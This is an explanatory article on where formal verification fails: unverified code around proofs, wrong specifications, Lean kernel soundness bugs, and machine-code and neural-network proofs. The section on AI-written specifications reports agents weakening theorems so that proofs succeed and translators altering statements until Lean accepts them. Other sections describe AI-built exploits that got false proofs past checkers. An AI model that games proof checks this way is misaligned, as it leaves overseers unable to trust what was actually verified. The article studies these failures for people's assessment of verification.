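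The blogger had a Claude agent test the code, first removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 attack files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, but it found one in Lean itself. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and had never been verified.

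The memory error comes from an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. Numbers on a 64-bit machine wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but reads the file into them as if there were room for n. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the size given in its header makes the sum wrap around. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post was last edited.

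The crash needs a similar file, one that lists its contents as several exabytes in size. The program tries to allocate that much memory, fails and stops, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the file. Both bugs begin in the unverified parser, which passes a number from an untrusted file to the runtime without checking it. The round-trip theorem could not have prevented either bug, because it covers data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would write the file by hand.

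The 106 million runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but this is weaker evidence that the code is correct than so many runs would normally provide. The testing tools watched for crashes and memory errors, whereas an error in the compression algorithm would more likely have produced wrong output. Lean also prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, and the unproved parser had none either, apart from the overflow in the runtime.

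### The libcrux dispute

In 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi and the company Cryspen argued publicly over where the boundary of a verified library was. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code. Cryspen develops the library, libcrux, which is a cryptographic library written in Rust. It uses a tool called hax to translate Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs, and verifies many of the core modules there. Kobeissi's paper calls Cryspen "CE Labs".

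On 5 February Kobeissi published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries, alongside one that someone else had reported in November 2025. All six were in code without proofs. In `hpke-rs`, a library for encrypting messages to a public key, the 32-bit message counter could wrap around to zero, which made the library reuse nonces, numbers that must never repeat under the same key. With one common cipher, an attacker who sees a repeated nonce can forge messages. The library also omitted a required check on public keys, so an attacker could force the shared secret to be zero.

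A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), arguing that bugs in unverified parts should be expected. His evidence was HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It combines 135,000 lines of C and assembly, generated from 245,000 lines of verified F* code, with about 1,800 lines of handwritten, unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for instance in code that handles the order in which different processors store the bytes of a number. The unverified C makes up little more than 1 percent of the library's C and assembly, so bugs were far denser there.

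Bhargavan acknowledged two of the libcrux bugs and described one as a personal mistake, in code that never ran on the Arm machines used for testing. The post announced that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely and clarifying its policy on security reports. It did not mention `hpke-rs`. It said of the verified code, "So far, no bugs have been found," and invited people to look for them.

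Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, accepted the invitation. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three errors, all concerning ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers.

ML-KEM compresses numbers before sending them, and Cryspen's specification used the wrong constant to expand them again. To expand a d-bit number x, the receiver multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then discard the remainder, so the formula should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and is correct for compression, which divides by 3329. With d = 4 and x = 1, the specification gives (3329 + 1664)/16, which rounds down to 312, but the correct answer is 208. The specification is wrong on every input for four of the five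 values of d that ML-KEM uses. For the fifth, d = 11, it is wrong for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs and correct for the rest, including zero, so Symbolic Software was mistaken in writing that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values.

The second error was also in the specification. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation and has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. One line of the encryption specification omitted this conversion. The Rust code was right in both cases, and an English comment beside the second piece of code described the correct step.

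The third was a false lemma, apparently copied from a neighboring function, that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. A prover would have rejected it, but none had checked it. Cryspen's build scripts list the slower modules separately, and the tool accepts the proofs of those modules without checking them. Symbolic Software found no script or automatic run that turned the checking on. A status file nevertheless listed the module containing the lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan had written in the post that Cryspen merges a change only after all the code passes verification, which is hard to reconcile with these scripts.

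Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith. It says Cryspen's chief executive copied and merged the fixes four days later. In his post, Bhargavan asks reviewers to be constructive and patient but doesn't discuss the episode.

The June revision of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine are in unverified code. One of these, a mix-up of byte order between two versions of the same code, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are the three errors above and a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature standard. Kobeissi counts these four as within Cryspen's verification boundary.

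Kobeissi himself describes the four as errors in specifications and proofs, and for the two ML-KEM specifications the running code was correct. Bhargavan's sentence about verified code is therefore still true if "verified" means that a tool has checked a proof against the right specification. But a proof that nobody runs gives no more assurance than a code comment, and a user who relied on the status file could not have known which modules were verified in that sense.

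Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The projects differed mainly in how they managed the boundary, which included documenting it, running the proofs automatically and telling users what the proofs covered. This difference is more useful to know than the count of thirteen because it suggests that some of the harm can be avoided without new mathematics.

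A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines hax itself and gives five examples of Rust code that compiles, passes its tests and translates into F* without a warning, yet has a security hole. In some, the F* version differs in meaning from the Rust code. Kobeissi created the holes on purpose, so the examples show that hax can hide a security hole, but not how often this happens by accident.

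### The searches side by side

Specifications and proofs have their own column in the table because the sources classify errors in them differently. Fonseca and colleagues treat these errors as failures of what the verified code relied on, while Kobeissi places them inside the boundary. The column also includes models of the hardware.

| Program and source | Property with a proof | Search | Inside the boundary: proved code | Specifications, models and proofs | Outside the boundary: unproved code and tools |
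|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Compiled code behaves like the source | About six years of processor time on random programs | 0 cases of wrong code | 2 | 6 in the front end |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | Servers behave as the specification requires | Code review and testing | 0 in the protocols | 3 | 13 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | Decompression undoes compression | About 106 million fuzzing runs | 0 memory errors | 0 | 2 |
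| libcrux and `hpke-rs` (Kobeissi) | Correctness and absence of run-time errors, for some modules | Expert audit | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| HACL* (Bhargavan) | Memory safety and correctness | Nine years of use | 0 | 2 | "several", mostly in handwritten C |

The CompCert row excludes a few crashes of the compiler itself. The HACL* row comes from a developer's recollection, not a study.

### Moving the boundary outward

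The obvious response to bugs outside the boundary is to move the boundary. The most ambitious way is to prove properties of the compiled program, the bytes that the processor runs. As with seL4, this removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, along with any formal account of what C or Rust code means. The proof must also cover libraries and runtimes linked into the program. A proof that the compiled lean-zip handles every ZIP file safely would have had to account for the sum that wrapped around to 23.

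Until recently, such proofs took far too much work for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with a company called Theorem. The work started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library there comes with small test programs, each of which feeds arbitrary bytes to one of the library's functions. Fuzzing runs such a program on as many inputs as time allows. Claude turned the same test into a theorem about every input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

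Claude proved that compiled programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs compiled for RISC-V processors. The kernel of Rocq, its small proof-checking core, checked each proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, with roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

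The proofs assume that the models of RISC-V instructions and of how Linux answers a program's requests are accurate. They also assume that each program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its libraries instead of loading them when it starts. OpenNET also lists abnormal behavior of real hardware among the things the proofs leave out, which would include Rowhammer. The property they prove is modest. A compression library that returned garbage without crashing would satisfy it, and an application gets no guarantee if it calls a library in a way that none of the tests do.

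Another problem is that a proof about a binary applies only to that binary. Anthropic's programs used musl, a compact version of the standard C library, on RISC-V. As Anthropic acknowledged, most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with the larger glibc. Their copies are different binaries, produced by a different part of the compiler, so the compiler is back in their trusted computing base. These users still benefit from the patches and have good evidence that the source code is sound, but they don't have a proof about the binaries they run.

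The security firm Zellic is trying to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an x86 Linux program with glibc built in, from the moment the kernel starts it until it exits. The function that compares two strings shows why this is difficult. It takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, but the version glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps, and glibc calls it before the program's own code starts.

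Zellic's theorem assumes that the program runs on the exact processor model its researchers used, that Linux never refuses certain memory requests, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. It allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as every run that gets past start-up ends as specified. These conditions are narrow, but Leip lists them, and a reader can check most of them against a given machine.

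*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind Signal, down to Arm machine instructions. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. A person guides the agent that writes the specifications. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports only "more than three million".

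The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that nobody has proved. They cover only a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, which contains part of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Since the proofs apply to one Arm binary, a bug like the byte-order mix-up in libcrux could still affect users whose devices run another version of the code.

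Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes proofs about binaries but thinks they solve a small part of the problem. The trusted surface is "still huge", because one has to trust models of the machine and of Linux processes, which themselves need checking. Keles also notes that anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program on the input, whereas a proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a mistake anywhere in the definitions can undo it without any visible sign.

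"Huge" is an exaggeration when measured in lines, since the trusted part in DeepMind's case is about one line for every 250 lines of proof. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully, given that the mismatch Murray and van Oorschot found in an Arm model was hidden among about 7,000. Leip's answer is that the processor model and the proof checker need validating once, and every later proof can use them. People can also test such a model against real chips, as Revizor does for leaks.

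However, if the shared model of RISC-V or Linux is wrong in a way that matters, many of Anthropic's 239 theorems could stop applying to real machines at once, whereas a mistake in the handwritten C of HACL* affects only HACL*. The overflow in Lean's runtime was also in shared code, and it affected programs that had nothing to do with ZIP files.

Keles also worries about who checks the definitions. Verified compilers and kernels used to take teams many years, and they still had bugs even though reviewers studied them closely and other researchers built on them. AI has now made proofs much easier to produce, and Keles guesses that the amount of "formally verified" software has grown a thousandfold as a result. The number of reviewers has not grown at that rate. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software verified and instead name the properties they have proved and the parts they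 trust. Keles notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did state their limits.

### How much the counts show

The zeros in the table show that the proof tools work, but not that verification makes software more reliable. Unless the checker is faulty, almost any bug in a proved program comes from the specification or the assumptions and is counted in another column. The column for proved code would therefore be close to zero however many bugs the programs had in total. Testing whether verification improves reliability would require comparing that total with the total for a similar program without proofs.

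Yang and colleagues came nearest to a fair comparison of verified and unverified software, because they fed the same kind of random programs to every compiler. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, against about a dozen in CompCert, which is verified. However, CompCert performs far fewer optimizations than the other two, so part of its advantage may come from having less code in which to make a mistake. Fonseca and colleagues read bug reports for unverified distributed systems and found protocol bugs, which suggests that the proofs had prevented some in the verified systems. But the unverified systems were in heavy use and the verified ones were research prototypes, so users had far more chances to find bugs in the unverified ones.

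The rows also reflect different search efforts, so a program with two known bugs may have had fewer people looking at it. Six years of processor time and a night of fuzzing differ in scale, but both are automatic and test proved and unproved code alike, whereas an auditor chooses what to read. Fonseca and colleagues were studying the assumptions behind the proofs, so one would expect them to find bugs there. Kobeissi's later findings came from reading specifications, which fuzzing does not test.

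The choice of programs also biases the evidence. People examine verified software when it is famous or boldly advertised, and an audit that finds nothing seldom becomes a paper. Success stories have a similar bias. Anthropic has published specifications for some test programs that it could not prove safe, so the figure of 239 counts only successes.

The same project also tested a specification directly. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, which leaves roughly 850 disagreements, all in edge cases the researchers already knew about. This test applies Csmith's method to a specification and measures how often it disagrees with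 the real software, whereas the other studies could only give examples of such disagreements.

Anthropic's 123 libraries could also provide the comparison missing from the table. They had been fuzzed extensively before anyone tried to prove anything about them, and the attempt still exposed hundreds of bugs. If people keep fuzzing the patched versions for a few years, in the x86 and Arm builds used every day, they will learn how many crashes the proofs failed to prevent.

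## Can the specification or the proof checker itself be wrong?

Both the specification and the proof checker can be wrong, though checkers are wrong much less often. In libcrux, two specifications were wrong even though the code was correct. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems found several ways to make the proof checker Lean accept false theorems.

### Three bad specifications for sorting

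Suppose a programmer wants a routine that puts a list of numbers in order, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. This program satisfies the specification:

`sort(list) = []`

A specification for a sorting program is wrong if it requires the output to be in order but leaves out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification, and the proof would take one step, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

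The programmer then adds that a number must appear in the output if and only if it appears in the input. This misstates the requirement, because it ignores how often each number appears. A program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would pass. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input.

The programmer fixes that, then restricts the theorem to lists with at least one number and fewer than MAX, a limit defined in another file. If someone has left MAX at 0, no list meets the condition. The specification is then vacuous, so every program satisfies it, again including the one that returns an empty list.

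Mathematicians can make the same mistakes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. Formally, there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Swapping the two halves gives "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function, since x can equal y. Lean accepts both statements as well formed and will accept a proof of either. Leaving out "nonempty" is less dangerous, because the theorem is then false and the attempt to prove it will fail.

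### KRACK

In 2017 an attack called KRACK broke Wi-Fi encryption by violating a requirement that nobody had specified. When a phone joins a network that uses WPA2, the usual standard at the time, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on a secret key. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker replays messages or tampers with them. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as it never repeats a combination of key and nonce. For over a decade nobody found an attack other than guessing the password, as Vanhoef noted in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017).

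Repeating a nonce with the same key can expose messages. The phone turns the key and the nonce into a string of random-looking bits, and flips each bit of the message where that string has a 1. Suppose the phone uses the string 1010 for two messages, 0110 and 0011. It sends 1100 and 1001. An eavesdropper sees that these differ in the second and fourth bits, so the original messages differ there too. Anyone who can guess one message can then work out the other. To avoid this, WPA2 uses a packet counter in the nonce. The counter starts at 0 when the phone installs the key, and goes up with every packet.

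Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven found a way to reset the counter. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message of the handshake, and confirms this with the fourth. If an attacker between the two devices blocks the confirmation, the router resends the third message in case it was lost. The phone then installs the same key again, which resets the counter to 0, so its next packets reuse earlier nonces.

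The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake still holds. The theorem about the encryption also holds, but its condition on nonces is no longer met. Someone needed to prove that the phone never reinstalls a key it is already using, but neither proof included that requirement. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two parts together. He also blamed the standard, which was hard for researchers to obtain and didn't formally describe the handshake's states. The damage varied between devices. Android 6 installed an all-zero key when it received the repeated message, whereas Windows and iOS rejected the message.

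The first fixes also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their fix worked, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers published new variants of the attack that got around both.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show KRACK. Such models usually assume perfect cryptography, where an attacker can read an encrypted message only with the key. KRACK cannot happen under that assumption, so they added a rule that lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce. They also included a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but affects when keys get reinstalled. When they left out the countermeasures, the model showed KRACK. When they included some of the later countermeasures, the automatic prover Tamarin proved that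 the keys stay secret. The run without countermeasures matters as much as the proof, because a model that cannot represent KRACK would provide no evidence that a fix works.

### Errors in Amazon's specifications

Amazon Web Services maintains aws-c-common, a C library of basic data structures such as lists and strings. It comes with 169 small proofs, each about a single function, and Amazon reruns them whenever the code changes. A bounded model checker checks each proof by turning the function and its specification into a logical formula and searching for an input that violates the specification. If there is none, the function meets its specification for data up to a fixed size.

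Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year moving these proofs to other tools. They report no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications, some of them at least two years old. One, in simplified form, looks like this:

`if (a < b - 5 && a >= b + 5) assert(c > 0);`

No number is both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, so the program never reaches the assertion and it can't fail. The author had written "and" instead of "or". Amazon's coverage report showed that the line never ran, but apparently nobody noticed. Lines can go unused for good reasons, so such a report doesn't give a clear pass or fail.

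Priya and colleagues caught this error with vacuity detection, which warns about any assertion that no run reaches. The method has some practical problems because compilers delete unreachable code, sometimes including the assertions being checked, and a list of everything deleted is too long to be useful.

Another specification error went unnoticed because the proof covered only some inputs. One function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large, but its specification tested whether the sum was too large. If both numbers are 2³², the product overflows and the sum doesn't, so the proof should have failed even though the code was correct. Trying every value took too long, however, so the author had restricted one number to either 0 or the largest possible value. With 0, neither the product nor the sum can overflow. With the largest value, the sum overflows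 whenever the product does, so the proof didn't catch the error.

Amazon corrected the specification to use the checker's built-in test for multiplication overflow. But when Amazon compiles the library for the checker, the function under test uses the same built-in test, so the corrected proof compares the test with itself and covers none of the code that customers run. A similar substitution hid a possible bug in the library. A function that tests whether memory is all zeros reads the memory in a way that C leaves undefined, and the checker never examined that code. Priya and colleagues don't know whether this causes trouble in practice.

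Vacuity detection also led them indirectly to an error. They had first assumed that memory requests always succeed, which made some assertions unreachable. When they let requests fail, one proof broke because the definition of a valid buffer allowed one with nonzero capacity but no memory allocated to it. After they reported this, Amazon reviewed all its proofs of this type and fixed numerous other problems.

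### A zero-knowledge protocol that leaked

A zero-knowledge protocol lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that proves it. Researchers modeled one such protocol, Line-Point Zero-Knowledge, in EasyCrypt, a proof tool for cryptography, and generated a program from the model that they described as high-assurance.

*Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) describes attacks on both of the protocol's main guarantees. Vitor Pereira had also helped build the program that these attacks broke. A dishonest prover can make an honest verifier accept a false statement, because the original team made a mistake in the proof that was meant to rule this out. A verifier can also recover the secret, because the formal definition of "without revealing" was too weak for this type of protocol. The team had inherited that definition, so other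 proofs that use it may have the same weakness.

Unlike most of Amazon's errors, these hid serious flaws in the program itself. Only reading the definitions could have caught them, and a machine-checked proof tends to discourage people from doing that.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel, which checks each proof, can have soundness bugs. Such a bug can let someone prove False, the statement that is never true, and from it any other statement.

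Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program could already defeat the check in cruder ways, so the bug created no new danger. For proofs whose author may be dishonest, the developers recommend a separate tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

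The second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a repository, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The repository contained no real counterexample, but Lean's kernel accepted the proof. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

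On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, the blogger who had tested lean-zip, reduced the repository to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

The postmortem traces the false proof to two unrelated bugs. Lean lets users define new types of data, and a type can have a parameter that its definition never uses. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped such a parameter before checking it, so it accepted nonsense in that position. Nanoda did check that position, but it failed to check the name of a type in one kind of expression, and the proof used one of those expressions. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that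 the AI model had seen Chen's report.

"This is going to keep happening," de Moura said, as quoted in Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). The next release, Lean 4.33.0, came out on 10 August and fixed three more soundness bugs, including one that affected comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0*, 2026). Lean 4.33.1 fixed others eleven days later (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1*, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find one of these, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it.

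The table compares three checkers on four of these bugs. The third, lean4lean, is a version of the official kernel rewritten in Lean.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | affected | not affected | affected |
| Faulty test for whether a term is a proposition (August) | affected | affected | believed not affected |
| Faulty memory of earlier comparisons (August) | affected | rejected both exploits | not reported |
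| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime (August) | affected | not affected | not reported |

Each of the three checkers had at least one of the four bugs, but no single bug is known to have affected all three. To get a false theorem past several checkers, an attacker needs one proof that fools each of them, as the Collatz proof did with two bugs. This is easier when one checker derives from another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean probably shares some bugs with the official kernel because it derives from it. Yet in one case nanoda, which was written separately, had the same bug as the official kernel, and lean4lean apparently did not. Running more checkers helps, but nobody can calculate how much by assuming that their errors are independent. The developers also urge users to keep nanoda up to date, because the old version accepted the Collatz proof.

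These bugs are no reason to doubt the proofs that AI systems have produced in mathematics. The July exploit had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches it. Ordinary proofs contain no such definitions, and anyone can recheck them with the repaired kernel and a current independent checker. The risk is greatest for people who automatically accept proofs from a human or AI with something to gain from getting an invalid proof past the checker.

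Some proofs also rely on more than the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text.

### When AI writes the specification

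If a person writes the specification and an AI system writes the program and the proof, a wrong program should fail the check. If the AI system writes all three, it can make a proof succeed by changing what has to be proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug.

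*FaithformBench* (2026) includes the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, which is 9 times 5. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned the claim into a theorem about whole numbers x. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and can be proved even though the original claim is false.

*FaithformBench* measures how often this happens. It takes correct steps from mathematical arguments, alters them to make them wrong, and has AI systems translate them into Lean. If Lean can prove the translation of a wrong step, the system must have changed the step's meaning. Some changes produce statements that no prover settles either way, so the method gives only a minimum rate. All four specially trained translators changed many wrong steps into true ones, while general-purpose models did so much less often. Tolmach and Klaus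 add that the translators that were best at translating correct statements made this error most often.

*LeanSide* (2026) found one reason a formal translation can misrepresent the original proof. The system checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such an expression as malformed, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake even though the system had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

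Specifications for programs have similar problems. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a GPT-5.3 model wrote specifications for programming-contest problems in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, tests rejected 191. When the same model acted as a judge, it approved 49 of those 191, about a quarter, so using a model to check its own specifications is a weak safeguard.

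Errors in a specification can also come from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied the specifications that models write when the accompanying program is wrong. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the other specifications at least made verification fail, which warns the user. Less often, the verifier accepted the wrong program, usually because the model had copied the program's error into the specification rather than because the specification was too weak. These rates are uncertain because the study classed about 42 percent of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications as inconclusive.

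A specification of a whole system can pass its checks and still misdescribe the system. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd, a widely used database, in a formal language called TLA+. Claude produced almost exactly the specification printed in the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's protocol, Raft. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, specifications scored nearly 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real code. Newer AI models will probably do better, but a user can't tell from a higher average whether a particular specification is right.

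### Catching a bad specification

One remedy is to test the specification before proving anything. *VerusEval* (2026) uses three kinds of test case. The specification must accept correct input-output pairs, which for the sorting routine would include the input [3, 1, 3] with the output [1, 3, 3]. It must reject wrong outputs, such as [] or [1, 3] for the same input. It must also exclude inputs that the program should never receive.

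These tests catch all three bad sorting specifications. The first accepts the output [], the second accepts [1, 3], and the vacuous one excludes the valid input [3, 1, 3]. *VerusEval* requires a specification to allow the input in both kinds of pair, so a specification cannot pass by excluding every input. Vacuity detection alone would miss the first two, because the program reaches their checks and passes them.

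Checking a specification with test cases brings back the uncertainty that proof was meant to remove, now about the specification. Someone must also know the right output for each test, which is easy for sorting but much harder for a specification of what counts as harm by an AI system.

Rejecting a specification whenever a model fails to prove that it passes a test would also rule out many good ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tested whether models could prove in Rocq that individual test cases satisfy a specification. Even with specifications written by people, Gemini 3 Pro Preview proved the first test case only about 76 percent of the time, and it did considerably worse on full sets of tests. One common cause of failure was that Rocq had already completed part of the proof automatically, so the model's remaining steps no longer fitted.

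Tolmach and Klaus recommend comparing a model of existing software with the software itself on random inputs, as Anthropic did with its description of Python. They also prefer to turn code into a model with a fixed translator rather than an AI system, because correcting one of the translator's rules corrects every translation that uses it.

People still have to read the final statement. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues published an audit document for a zero-knowledge system whose Lean proofs were written mostly by Claude. The document helps readers compare the Lean definitions and theorems with those in the original paper, but it acknowledges that no formal guarantee connects the two. This comparison takes much less time than reading the proofs, but the reader must understand both the cryptography and Lean.

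## Have proofs about neural networks failed in the same ways?

Most failures of verified software have a counterpart in proofs about neural networks. Researchers have found proofs that ignored rounding, verifiers with bugs, and correct proofs attached to wrong answers. The usual specification fits on one line, so errors like the one in Cryspen's description of ML-KEM are less likely, but it covers little of what people want from a network.

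### What a robustness certificate covers

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a score for every class it knows. Its answer N(x) is the class with the highest score for the input x. Changes too small to see can alter this answer, and researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that none exists within a stated distance ε of x:

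`for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then N(x′) = N(x)`

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often measured as the largest change to any one pixel. This is a worst-case guarantee, because it covers every input in the range, including those an attacker would choose.

A verifier can't try all these inputs, so it calculates bounds on what each layer of the network can output. Suppose a network has one input and two neurons. The first neuron doubles the input and the second leaves it unchanged, but each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and outputs "stop" if the difference is positive and "go" otherwise. If x is 3 and ε is 0.5, the input lies between 2.5 and 3.5, the first neuron's output between 5 and 7, and the second's between 2.5 and 3.5. The difference is at least 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so the network outputs "stop"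 for every input in this range and the verifier can issue a certificate.

The true minimum is 2.5, because the difference is x. The bound is lower because it pairs the first neuron's smallest output with the second's largest, and no single input produces both. If ε is 1.2, the same method gives 3.6 − 4.2 = −0.6. The answer is still always "stop", but a negative bound doesn't prove it. The verifier can then split the range at 3 and bound each half separately. The new bounds are 0.6 and 1.8, and because both are positive, they are enough for a certificate.

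The best current verifiers combine splitting with tighter bounds than these. A sound verifier can also be complete, meaning it eventually settles every case. With a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some cases open, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out. Complete verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness and keep soundness.

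### How far the verifiers reach

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams entered in 2025 and faced 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 report lists thirteen tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A tool settles a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

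| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice stays within set limits | 186 of 186 |
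| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |

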